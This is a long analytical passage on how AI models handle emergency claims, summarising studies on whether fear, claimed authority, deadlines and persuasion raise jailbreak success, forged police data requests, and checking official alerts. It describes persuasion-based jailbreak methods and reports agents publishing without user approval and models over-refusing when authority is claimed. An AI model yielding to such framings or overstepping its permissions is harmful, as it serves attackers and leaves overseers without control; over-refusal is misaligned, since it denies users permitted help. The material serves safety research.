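The answer opens with an action, as the manuals recommend, and explains it in terms of her father's needs. The link lets her confirm the order without a new search. The uncertainties are limited to the county's decision and the storm's timing, and neither changes what she should do. The answer also includes a warning that the details may change with the next forecast, and a second option in case the helpline is busy.

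The model has to check the forecast and the county's orders before it gives times and zones, but as with most safety advice, it doesn't need to verify her story.

Some current models would spoil this answer by putting caveats before the advice. Others would spoil it by making urgent action conditional on a further check, as most of the free-text answers did in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' triage test. The model already has enough information here to advise her to leave. Follow-up questions are often useful, but it can ask whether she has a car after giving that advice.

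Another habit is to give a generic referral, such as "Follow the instructions of local officials." This sounds responsible, but it doesn't help someone who has already read the instructions, which don't yet cover what people in Zone B should do. OpenAI's approved gas-leak answer had a similar weakness. A referral is useful when it includes which office to call, why to call it and what to do if nobody answers.

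These examples come from medical tests and a company's rulebook, so they don't show how often models answer hurricane questions badly. A provider could measure this before the next storm season by having emergency managers check a few hundred answers for a clear action, a time, a source and a fallback. The test should include models without live search. Such a model has no access to the county's current orders, and its answer should include one sentence saying so, but the answer can still advise her to move her father before the power fails.

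## Whether talk of an emergency weakens models' refusals

The woman in Zone B wanted help that any model should give, so it hardly mattered whether her story was true. The truth matters much more when someone says that lives are in danger to get an answer the model would ordinarily refuse. If such claims worked reliably, they would be jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its rules forbid. Researchers measure how well jailbreaks work by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

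No published experiment seems to have varied only whether the user claims there is an emergency. The closest ones tested frightening scenes, frightened wording, deadlines and claimed authority.

### A hurricane in the system instructions

*FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 520 harmful requests, each time with a short text in the system instructions. Five of the texts were stressful stories, including ones about a hurricane, a home invasion and a highway collision. Six were relaxing, and two were dull passages about a legislature and a vacuum cleaner. The user's message contained only the harmful request. A separate AI classifier, which did not see the added text, judged whether the model had clearly complied.

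The models fulfilled 2.61% of requests after a stressful story and 1.58% after a neutral text. That is a relative rise of 65% but only one percentage point, or about one extra fulfilled request in every 97. After a relaxing story the rate was 1.61%, about the same as after a neutral text. With no added text the rate was 1.81%, and compared with that, stressful stories added 0.8 points, or 44%.

Five models showed a statistically significant effect. The largest relative rise was in Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, whose compliance rate went from 1.25% to 3.77%. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no significant effect, but the experiment could easily have missed one. Claude's odds of complying rose about as much as those of Gemini 3 Flash, whose rise was significant, but Claude complied so rarely that its odds ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.49 to 9.96. Claude's compliance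 rate rose by 0.23 percentage points, and GPT-5-mini's by 0.08.

Kuznetsov and colleagues give results by scene only for the five downloadable models, which complied more often than the others.

| Scene | Short version | Long version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambush | 4.19% | 4.54% |
| Home invasion | 4.12% | 3.42% |
| Hurricane | 3.77% | 3.23% |
| Highway collision | 3.69% | 3.73% |
| Military | 3.23% | 2.85% |
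| Indian summer (relaxing) | 2.62% | 3.04% |
| Vacuum cleaner (neutral) | 2.54% | None |
| Legislature (neutral) | 2.35% | None |

The hurricane scene had about the average effect for a stressful scene. The long version of one relaxing scene had nearly as large an effect as the long hurricane story, and a larger effect than the long military one. With only five stressful and two neutral texts, some of the overall difference may come from those particular texts rather than from stress.

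The experiment also tested a stressful scene rather than an emergency claim. The scene was in the system instructions, which the provider or a business normally writes, and it had nothing to do with the request. Nobody in the experiment said that a harmful answer would save lives. A real emergency claim comes from the user and offers a reason to comply, which could make it more effective than a background story or make the model more likely to treat the request as suspect. We can't tell from this experiment which would happen.

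It is closer to a business building a crisis chatbot and filling its system instructions with descriptions of the disaster. A provider that adds an emergency notice during a flood would be doing something similar, though in drier language. Either could rerun its usual jailbreak tests with the new text before the text goes live.

### Frightened wording

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) put the emotion into the request itself. They took 512 harmful prompts from three collections, rewrote them in eleven styles, and tested them on 16 models, most of them small. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

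Fearful prompts succeeded 6.9%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time in the three collections. In the third, most of the successes came from prompts that had failed in their plain form. But curious prompts succeeded about as often as fearful ones (6.9%, 12.2% and 13.8%), and compassionate ones only slightly less often. Desperate pleading, which sounds more like an emergency, succeeded only 4.0%, 11.4% and 4.7% of the time, and threats even less often. It's hard to attribute the successes to fear when curiosity works about as well. Perhaps both make a request sound like it comes from an ordinary person who wants help.

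The study's headline figure, a rise of up to 57 percentage points, comes from one small Llama model. It seems to count a prompt as successful if any of the eleven styles worked. An attacker can try all eleven, but the figure doesn't measure the effect of sounding afraid.

Panda and Rai also tested a defence in which a second model rewrites each message in a neutral tone before the main model receives it. On the third collection, this cut Grok 4's rate from 28.5% to 5.5%. In some cases the rate fell far below that of the original, unstyled prompts, so the rewriting must have removed more than tone. This would be a worry in a disaster, because a rewrite could leave out the emergency itself, for example by turning "please help, my father's oxygen machine has stopped" into a general question about oxygen machines.

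### Deadlines and famous names

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each asking how to make one of six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a matched control of similar length and tone. Across seven techniques, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

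Two of the techniques bear on emergencies. When the request came from a famous expert instead of a stranger, compliance rose from 25% to 35%. A countdown implying that time was running out raised it from 54% to 63%. Even without time pressure, the countdown's control prompts got much more compliance (54%) than the expert prompts did (35%). The format of the request therefore mattered more than either appeal, and Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of techniques.

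GPT-5 mini's and Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals barely changed in the stress experiment, yet persuasion worked on both models here. The choice of requests probably explains much of the difference. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models only sometimes helped with, while nearly every model refused the 520 requests in the stress experiment. Persuasion is more likely to change a model's response to a borderline request, and many of the hard questions in a disaster are borderline, such as how to convert a dose of one opioid into another.

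### Claimed authority

People who claim an emergency often claim a role too, and experiments on roles and expert backing disagree widely.

In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions using six persuasion techniques and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Citing experts or institutions worked best, with an average success rate of 70.5% across five small downloadable models, followed by logical argument at 69.1%. In English, though, citing authority ranked fifth of the six. Overall, persuasion raised the success rate over plain requests by 39 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 11 for Llama 3.1 8B, which already complied with many plain requests. The researchers did not test urgency or fear, and their prompts did not mainly test impersonation, since citing a human rights group's report is different from claiming to work for the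 group.

In one test of a medical model, claiming a doctor's endorsement weakened refusals more than insisting on an answer did. In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) asked the small model 250 questions that its maker says it shouldn't answer. Demanding an answer did not significantly change how often the model complied (29.0% to 32.1%). Adding that a doctor had already endorsed a dangerous course of action raised the compliance rate to 43.7%. For questions about skipping emergency care, the supposed endorsement raised compliance from 2% to 25%.

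Unlike misuse, this danger falls on the person asking. In a flooded town, someone may honestly repeat that "a doctor at the shelter said we can wait," and a model that defers to the absent doctor could keep a sick person at home. On drug interactions, however, citing a doctor made the model less likely to give a definite verdict (the rate fell from 87% to 51%). The three automated judges also agreed poorly with one another, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates.

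*Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) found that a false claim of professional authority made a Qwen model much more likely to answer risky questions about eating disorders, while a Gemma model kept refusing. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that when AI agents talked to each other, those in a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests.

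### The agent study that found no difference

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested whether claimed authority could make an AI agent overstep its permissions. The agent, a small Qwen model, was preparing factual briefs with help from other agents. One of them asked it to mark an unsupported figure as verified, or to publish the brief without its user's approval. In half of the matched trials, the requesting agent also claimed an official role.

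The claim of authority made no observed difference, but the test had little chance of finding one. The agent never marked the unsupported figure as verified, with or without the claim (0% in both sets of 60). This is a floor effect, because the claim had no successes to add to, and the neutral version may have been too easy to resist. When it lacked approval, the agent asked to publish every time, with or without the claim (100% in both), so a ceiling effect left no room for an increase. The result therefore isn't evidence that agents resist authority, and the requests to publish without approval are a serious failure that occurred even when no authority was claimed.

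A different appeal invoked an earlier, limited agreement to help. When the other agent did this, unauthorised requests rose from 43.3% to 96.7%, though the agreement was the same in both versions. Meincke and colleagues also found that compliance rose from 47% to 83% when the model had first agreed to a milder request. In emergencies, this may be a bigger problem than a dramatic opening plea. Someone could begin with first-aid questions, which the model should answer, and then claim that by answering them it had promised to keep helping.

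Every agent in Boots's study had a genuine identity, but that did not keep requests within bounds. Giving the main agent more detail about where a report came from raised violations from 47.5% to 76.25%. Adding checks on the evidence and on what the user had permitted cut violations to 15%. An agent therefore needs to know both whether an official is real and what that official may ask for.

### Pressure that backfires

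Claimed authority can make a model refuse more. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four models small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. Three of them refused significantly more often when the prompt claimed to come from a lawyer or a supreme court, while the fourth, Qwen 3, almost never refused anything. On average, the court claim led to more refusals than the lawyer claim. Two of the models refused prompts with these polite claims more often than prompts that openly tried to override their rules.

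A real fire officer could meet the same reaction. If safety training teaches a model that official-sounding claims are a common trick, stating a real job may make a refusal more likely than leaving it out. This would add to the over-refusal some models already show on medical material.

Pressure can also make agents less likely to do work they are allowed to do. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested agents under a combination of urgency, high stakes and a push towards a different action. Unauthorised actions rose from 18.0% to 23.9% in finance and stayed about the same in procurement and cybersecurity. The share of authorised actions that agents carried out fell by 16 to 26 percentage points across the three areas. Because the test combined three kinds of pressure, urgency may not be the cause. Still, an organisation that uses agents to order flood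 supplies should test whether urgent messages make them less likely to place authorised orders.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) covers the newest models in any of these persuasion tests, with conversations collected in August 2026. It tested an old sales technique of making a large request, getting a refusal, and then asking for less. Claude Opus 5 agreed to the smaller request 29.3% of the time with no earlier request, and 65.8% of the time when it had just refused the larger one. The same sequence lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 58.8% to 43.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.7% to 1.7%.

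The requests were for harsh opinions about institutions, so the rates provide little evidence about how models handle requests for dangerous information. But the models' opposite reactions are a good reason not to assume that an emergency claim would affect every new model alike. Jordan also took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Of these, 263 were no longer refused, so people living near a burning tank could probably get a general explanation just by asking for one.

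### Helpfulness against harm avoidance

The usual explanation for these effects comes from a 2023 analysis by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, which Kuznetsov and colleagues apply to stress. Developers train models to be helpful and to avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. A plea that someone will die makes helping seem more important, even though the requested information is no safer.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) formalizes this by treating a prompt as a goal (what the user wants done) plus a framing (how the user presents it). A new framing leaves the task's payoffs unchanged but changes how much weight the model gives them.

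An invented example shows how this could turn a refusal into an answer. Suppose a detail about chemical tanks has a benefit of 3 and a potential harm of 2, and the model counts harm double. The score is 3 − 4 = −1, so the model refuses. If a claimed emergency makes it count the benefit one and a half times, the score becomes 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, and it answers. If the potential harm were 50, the score would be 4.5 − 100 = −95.5, and the model would still refuse. This fits the pattern in which persuasion increased compliance more for borderline requests than for blatant ones.

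If the emergency is real and the asker is honest, the benefit of answering is greater, and a good model should give it more weight. But a lie about an emergency changes the model's judgment in the same way. Training a model to ignore all talk of emergencies would remove this weakness, but the model would then treat a patient who can't reach a pharmacy like one who can.

Wei and colleagues' other explanation is that safety training may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. If developers mostly train refusals on calm, plain requests, a model may handle the same request less well when it is part of a story about a hurricane. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that adding emotional contexts to the training would help in that case. This is more attractive than ignoring emergencies, because the training could include both honest pleas that deserve an answer and false ones that don't.

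There is also some evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who examined the internals of downloadable models and found that some attacks weaken the signals linked to refusal without removing the model's representation of the request as harmful. A model might therefore recognise that a request is dangerous and comply anyway. Pattison and colleagues found roughly the reverse in models that discussed why a rule might not deserve compliance but still refused to help. None of the experiments on stress or authority measured a model's internal signals during an emergency plea, so it remains a plausible guess that such pleas weaken refusals in this way.

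### The missing experiment

Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by writing each request in four versions of the same length and tone: one with no claim, one with a claimed emergency, one with a claimed professional role, and one with both. Comparing them would show whether models respond to the emergency, the role or the combination, which existing studies mostly don't separate. For example, *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 95% in several settings for prompts built around detailed situations, but its results can't show how much the situation itself contributed.

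The test should avoid requests that models always answer or always refuse, since these would produce the same floor and ceiling effects as in Boots's test. It should also include harmless questions, to catch models that become less helpful when a user sounds desperate. It should name both real and invented disasters, because a model with search can confirm that a real disaster happened and may then trust the rest of the user's story too readily.

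It would also need to cover current models. None of the persuasion tests described here seems to include a model released after August 2026. Results from Qwen3-8B or GPT-5-mini are a poor guide to much stronger systems, which may be better at detecting manipulation or may be more inclined to finish a task.

### Why a published exception would be a target

Attackers already try many kinds of false story, and most attempts fail. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, collected more than 440,000 attack instructions aimed at AI applications. In two public competitions, about 2% of the distinct attempts succeeded. One of the six mechanisms in their classification is changing the model's apparent reason to comply, as a false emergency claim does.

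A published emergency exception would save attackers much of that searching. Suppose a provider announced that its model would convert opioid doses for people whose pharmacies had closed in a declared disaster. Anyone who wanted a conversion to misuse a drug would know what to say. They could cite a real flood from the news, so the part of the story the model could check would be true. If one version failed, they could reword it and share whichever version worked.

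Honest users would gain less from publication, because hardly anyone reads an AI company's policies during a flood. An exception that depends on the right words could favour a liar, who would be sure to mention that the county has declared a disaster, over the woman with her neighbour's opioids, who might never mention it.

Keeping the exception secret wouldn't help for long, since people share prompts that work. It would also conflict with the case for telling users and researchers when a company changes its rules. It is safer to publish exceptions only where a false claim of an emergency would do little damage. For example, a provider can announce that its model gives fuller advice on storing insulin when pharmacies are shut.

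## Emergency requests for users' data and how they have been forged

Technology companies already have one emergency exception in which a false claim can do serious damage. In an emergency data request, police ask a company for a user's details without a court order, saying that someone's life is in danger. The company's staff, rather than an AI model, decide whether to agree. But like a model that receives an emergency claim, they have to judge whether anyone is really in danger and whether the person asking has the role they claim.

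### What US law allows

US law generally bars companies that carry or store people's messages from voluntarily giving them to the government. Police normally need a warrant for the messages and at least a subpoena for account details. An exception lets a provider disclose messages about an emergency to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously injured and that the disclosure can't wait, according to the U.S. Code (2010). A matching clause in the U.S. Code covers customer records, and the more recent text on FindLaw keeps the same test for messages. Congress passed the underlying law in 1986, and how far it applies to chatbots is unsettled, but OpenAI's policy follows it closely.

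The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so a company can legally refuse an emergency request. A provider can also use the exception without a request, to report a threat it has noticed to the police. No one has to declare an emergency first, so a kidnapping qualifies at any time. A declared emergency, such as a flood, isn't enough by itself to justify disclosing a resident's data.

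Staff who handle these requests have a reason to approve them. If they wrongly refuse one, the company may have to explain a death, whereas the harm from a mistaken approval falls on a customer who may never learn how a stranger got her address.

### How a request works

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure at one AI company. US police who have time must bring a subpoena, court order or warrant, and OpenAI releases the content of chats only for a warrant or its equivalent. In an emergency, an officer uses the same online portal but gives an explanation instead of a legal order:

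- the officer's name and contact details
- what the emergency is, and why there isn't time for the usual legal process
- which records the officer wants, and for what period
- how those records would help prevent the harm.

OpenAI then decides case by case. Its staff can check whether the officer's story is plausible, but everything on the list comes from the officer, and a careful liar can make a false story plausible. OpenAI normally notifies users before it gives their data to a government, but it can withhold notice when giving it could be dangerous. That is right if the user is holding a hostage, but if the request is forged, the person most likely to spot the lie won't hear about it before the data is handed over.

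AI companies still receive few emergency requests, going by OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the newer totals in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and a similar report by Anthropic.

| Company and period | Emergency requests | Requests where it gave data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 28 | Not stated |
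| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 0 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received, compared with 62 of 75 requests for content that came with legal process. Ten is a very small number, and a refusal doesn't mean that OpenAI suspected a forgery. The officer might have had time to get a warrant, or might have named an account that didn't exist.

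Larger platforms used to grant emergency requests far more often. NewsNation's *Apple, Meta turned over user data to hackers* reports that Apple received 1,162 emergency requests from 29 countries in the second half of 2020 and gave data in response to 93% of them. Meta received about 21,700 in the first half of 2021, or roughly 120 a day, and gave at least some data in 77% of cases. A forged request would have arrived among many genuine ones that staff were used to approving.

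### The forgeries of 2021

In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to criminals posing as police, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Meta Gave Data to Hackers Who Forged Legal Requests* (2022), which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The campaign began as early as January 2021, and researchers suspected that some of the forgers were minors in Britain and the United States, according to South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*. Snap, Snapchat's owner, also received a forged request, but it isn't clear whether it provided any data.

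Discord, a chat service, confirmed that it had given information to a forger, according to Reader Supported News' *Apple And Meta Shared Data With Hackers*. Discord said it had checked that the request came from a genuine police account and learned only later that a criminal had taken over the account.

Apple's guidelines allowed for a stronger check. They stated that an officer's supervisor "may be contacted" to confirm that an emergency request was legitimate, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022). There is no public account of whether Apple contacted a supervisor in these cases. Staff can easily skip an optional check when they are told that a child is missing.

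An address and a phone number are enough to harass someone at home. Releasing the contents of a chatbot account could do much more harm, because people write to chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. OpenAI's emergency clause isn't limited to account details, so it may also cover these conversations.

### What the FBI has warned since

By 2024 criminals were selling one another the method for forging emergency data requests. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were probably using hijacked US and foreign government email accounts to send fake requests. One criminal was offering lessons for $100, and another claimed to control government accounts from more than 25 countries. In December 2023, forgers were telling companies that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the information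 came immediately, which is much the same plea that OpenAI told its models to disregard.

PayPal turned down one forgery that looked well prepared. The sender presented it as a request under a treaty on legal assistance between countries, said it concerned a child trafficking investigation, and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI doesn't explain how PayPal caught it.

The FBI's main advice is to slow down, since criminals use urgency to cut checks short. It tells staff to look for altered documents, make sure the laws cited fit the country the request supposedly comes from, and contact both the sender and the agency if they have doubts. Contacting the agency is the better check if the company looks up the number itself, because a forger can include a phone number in the request.

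A portal like OpenAI's also helps, as long as logging in takes more than access to a police officer's inbox. Email remains a weak point elsewhere. *Revolut Gave Customer Data to Scammers After Fake Government Requests* (Waqas, 2026) reported in September that the financial app Revolut had handed over customers' passports, verification selfies and Bitcoin records to scammers who used a real government agency's email domain. It isn't clear that the scammers claimed an emergency, so the case is evidence about impersonating officials rather than about urgency.

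People often pose as police or other officials. The FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about this between January 2025 and July 2026, according to its *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026). Those scams targeted members of the public, though. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many emergency data requests are forged, and a company can count only the forgeries it catches.

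### A threat that OpenAI did not report

A provider can also see signs of danger and tell no one. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company had handled the shooter's accounts (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the first account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and told the police about it.

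Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that about a dozen employees had discussed the flagged messages and some wanted to alert the authorities. O'Leary's letter mentions the human review but no disagreement.

OpenAI had defended its decision by arguing that reporting people too readily could distress young users and invade their privacy, according to MobileSyrup (2026). This is a good argument against reporting everyone OpenAI bans, since many of them will be boasting or writing fiction, but it's less convincing for an account that worried the company's own reviewers. Still, nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

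Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and threatened to legislate if it didn't change its procedures, The Logic reported. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. It would now consider a referral even if a user hadn't revealed the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would report the June account if it were discovered now. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who return, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026).

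It is unclear when OpenAI changed the criteria. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", and OpenAI didn't answer when Global News asked for exact dates. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI apparently hadn't applied them to accounts it had already banned.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April. Automated tools flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They pass the most worrying cases on for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

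OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to contact the police much more often than it receives emergency requests from them.

A company that contacts law enforcement on its own initiative doesn't risk answering a forged request, but it must judge whether the user means what they typed. OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to a report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Brazilian authorities accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before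 his release in August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context, and a violent message can read very differently beside the reply that prompted it. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI saved a child's life or helped to jail an innocent man for nearly two months.

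There is also no way to judge the other referrals, because OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country or outcome. It has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, as *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to including referral counts by country. The most useful figure would be the number of referrals that the police found groundless.

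Legal pressure currently favours reporting more users. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). A user whom OpenAI wrongly reported would find it harder to get a government's backing.

OpenAI has also added a milder option, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if the user seems to be in trouble. A call from a friend or relative will often help a desperate person more than a visit from the police. But the feature works only for people who sign up, and someone planning an attack probably won't.

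### Whether a declaration should lower the threshold

The Ebola outbreak illustrates the public-health argument for disclosing more in a declared emergency. A man might tell a chatbot about his fever days before he sees a doctor. If the provider alerted health officials, they could treat him and trace the people he had met, most of whom never agreed to risk infection. Doctors in many countries already have to report certain infections without the patient's consent. But unlike a doctor who has examined the patient, a chatbot has only a description of symptoms, which might belong to the user's neighbour or to a character in a novel.

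The security argument for emergency requests is that police may not have time to get a warrant. After a bombing, the attackers may be planning another, and a threatening message is more likely than usual to be real. A disaster can also close the courts, so warrants take longer to get.

But the existing test already allows for all of this. A credible threat of a second bomb is a danger to life, and a closed court is a good answer to OpenAI's question about why there isn't time for legal process. A lower threshold would matter only when the provider doesn't have a good-faith belief that someone's life is in danger, which is also when the provider is most likely to be wrong.

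Loosening the rule for reporting users to the police could add far more false leads than real ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a million people in a region use a chatbot and ten of them are planning violence. Under a strict rule, the provider reports six of the ten, along with 20 harmless people. Under a looser rule, it reports seven of the ten and 500 harmless people. The looser rule gives the police one more real lead and 480 more false ones when they have few officers to spare. Even if the emergency doubled the number of attackers, the looser rule would add only about two real leads. The actual error rates are unknown, which is a reason for OpenAI to publish them before anyone loosens the rule.

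Privacy matters to public health too. People who expect a chatbot's provider to report them may stop asking about their symptoms, or may not mention a funeral they attended. If the long-running US opioid emergency declaration had lowered the threshold for disclosing users' data, drug users would have had the most to fear from asking how to avoid an overdose.

A lower threshold would help forgers as well, because they could cite a real disaster in a false request. Some genuine officials would abuse it too. A government like Hungary's, whose police detained people over Facebook posts about the pandemic, might ask an AI company which users had told its chatbot that the hospitals were empty.

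Health officials often need to know where a disease is spreading more than who has it, and a provider could give them regional counts of questions about symptoms without names. In a small village, though, even a count could identify one family. The counts can also mislead. Google's attempt to track flu through searches badly overestimated the 2012–13 season, and questions about fever would surely jump after any frightening news report.

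Companies can respond faster in an emergency without accepting weaker evidence. They can put more reviewers on duty. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up, so OpenAI may need more reviewers anyway. Companies can also agree on direct contacts with police forces beforehand, as OpenAI promised to do in Canada. When a request looks doubtful, a provider can preserve the records while the officer seeks a warrant. OpenAI already preserves records for up to 90 days when it receives a valid request. The delay could be fatal in a kidnapping, so staff should ring the officer's agency at once. If the company discloses someone's data, it should tell that person as soon as it is safe, because they may be the first to realise that the request was fake.

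## How an emergency claim could be checked

Suppose a chatbot user who claims to be on Toledo's hazardous-materials crew says a tank has exploded and asks at what temperature a second one would fail. Before giving the figure, the provider may want to check that a tank has exploded, that the user is on the crew and in Toledo, and that the crew needs the figure for its work. Confirming one of these does little to confirm the others. A liar could have read about the explosion in the news, and a real crew member could ask for something the crew doesn't need, out of curiosity or because of a grudge.

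### Official alerts that software can read

Governments already publish many warnings in a machine-readable form, so the existence of an emergency is the easiest part of a claim to check automatically. The usual format is the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a standard from the non-profit body OASIS. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol v1.2* (2010) explains that CAP lets officials send the same warning over many systems at once. An emergency policy needs a named hazard, an area and an end date. A CAP message has a labelled field for each, as well as for urgency, so a program can tell whether an alert covers a particular street without interpreting a press release.

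In the United States, these alerts travel through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which FEMA runs. The government created it in 2006, after difficulties in warning people about Hurricane Katrina, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026). More than 2,000 federal, state, tribal and local bodies now use it, according to FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2026), a proposal from the US communications regulator. An alert goes through these steps:

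1. A county official writes the alert in compatible software, which adds the county's digital signature.
2. IPAWS checks the signature and the format.
3. IPAWS checks whether the county may send that kind of alert for that area. If not, it rejects the alert for the channel concerned, according to FEMA's *Web-Service Interface Design Guidance (IDG)* (2024).
4. IPAWS adds its own signature and sends the alert to broadcasters, phone companies, weather radio and internet services.

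To make a digital signature, the sender's software reduces the message to a short fingerprint, or hash, and encrypts it with a private key that only the sender should have. The receiver's software decrypts the fingerprint with the matching public key, makes its own fingerprint of the message and compares the two. A match shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that text, but not that the text is true.

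Signing at the source matters because alerts pass through many servers. As a 2009 post on an OASIS mailing list explained, if each server trusts the one before it, a break-in at any of them can corrupt every message downstream. The final receiver can check a signed message without trusting the servers in between. OASIS added support for signatures in the 2010 version of CAP but left them optional, so a provider that reads alerts from many countries would have to find out which countries sign theirs.

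An AI provider could get US alerts from FEMA's *IPAWS All-Hazards Information Feed*, which is free to companies that sign an agreement with the agency. The feed includes every public alert sent to IPAWS, and software can filter the alerts by event and area. But each alert stays on the feed for 30 minutes at most. If Toledo's officials had sent their evacuation order through IPAWS at 10:50 p.m., a chatbot that checked the feed only when a resident asked at 11:30 would have missed the order. The provider should collect alerts continuously, keep each one until it expires, and remove any that officials cancel. FEMA's public archive is too slow for this because it has a 24-hour delay, according to TV Technology's *FEMA Makes Archive of IPAWS Alerts Available*.

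An emergency can be under way without appearing in the alert feed, because state and local officials don't have to send alerts. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama sent none about Katrina through the broadcast alert system before it made landfall. An alert also doesn't show that an emergency has been declared, since most tornado warnings expire without a declaration. A provider whose policy depended on declarations would need another source, such as FEMA's online list of federal disaster declarations. Alerts are more useful than declarations for most safety questions, because they come while people can still act on them.

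### Pasted alerts and web pages

Many users who claim an emergency will paste the text of an alert into the chat. Anyone could have typed that text, so the model should treat it as unproven, much as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gave pasted text no authority by default. Honest users will rarely be able to prove that the alert is real, because a screenshot or copied paragraph doesn't include the alert's digital signature.

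The provider's software can still use the pasted text to search the signed alerts for one with the same sender, area and time, and pass the result to the model. If there is no match, the alert may be false, or officials may have sent it by another route. The model should then say that it can't confirm the alert, but still help the user get to safety.

A web page is also weak evidence, even when the model finds it through search. A page on a county's own site is more credible than a paragraph in a chat, but criminals can copy the site or break into it. If a page includes an instruction for AI systems to answer all questions during the emergency, the model should ignore it.

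### How alerts have failed

In February 2013, hackers broke into the alert equipment of a Montana television station and warned viewers that the dead were rising from their graves. The equipment still had its factory password. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) lists this hoax and later attacks, including false alerts about a "radiological hazard" sent to cable subscribers in Washington state. In late 2025, hackers hijacked several radio stations and broadcast alert tones and a song with racial slurs, and successful attacks continued into 2026.

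The causes were often basic security lapses. REC Networks, which represents small radio stations, found 730 servers where anyone on the internet could reach an alert device's login page. During a national test in 2023, about 23% of the equipment ran outdated software or no longer received regular updates. In June 2026 the FCC ordered stations to replace default passwords on the equipment, install security updates promptly and put it behind a firewall.

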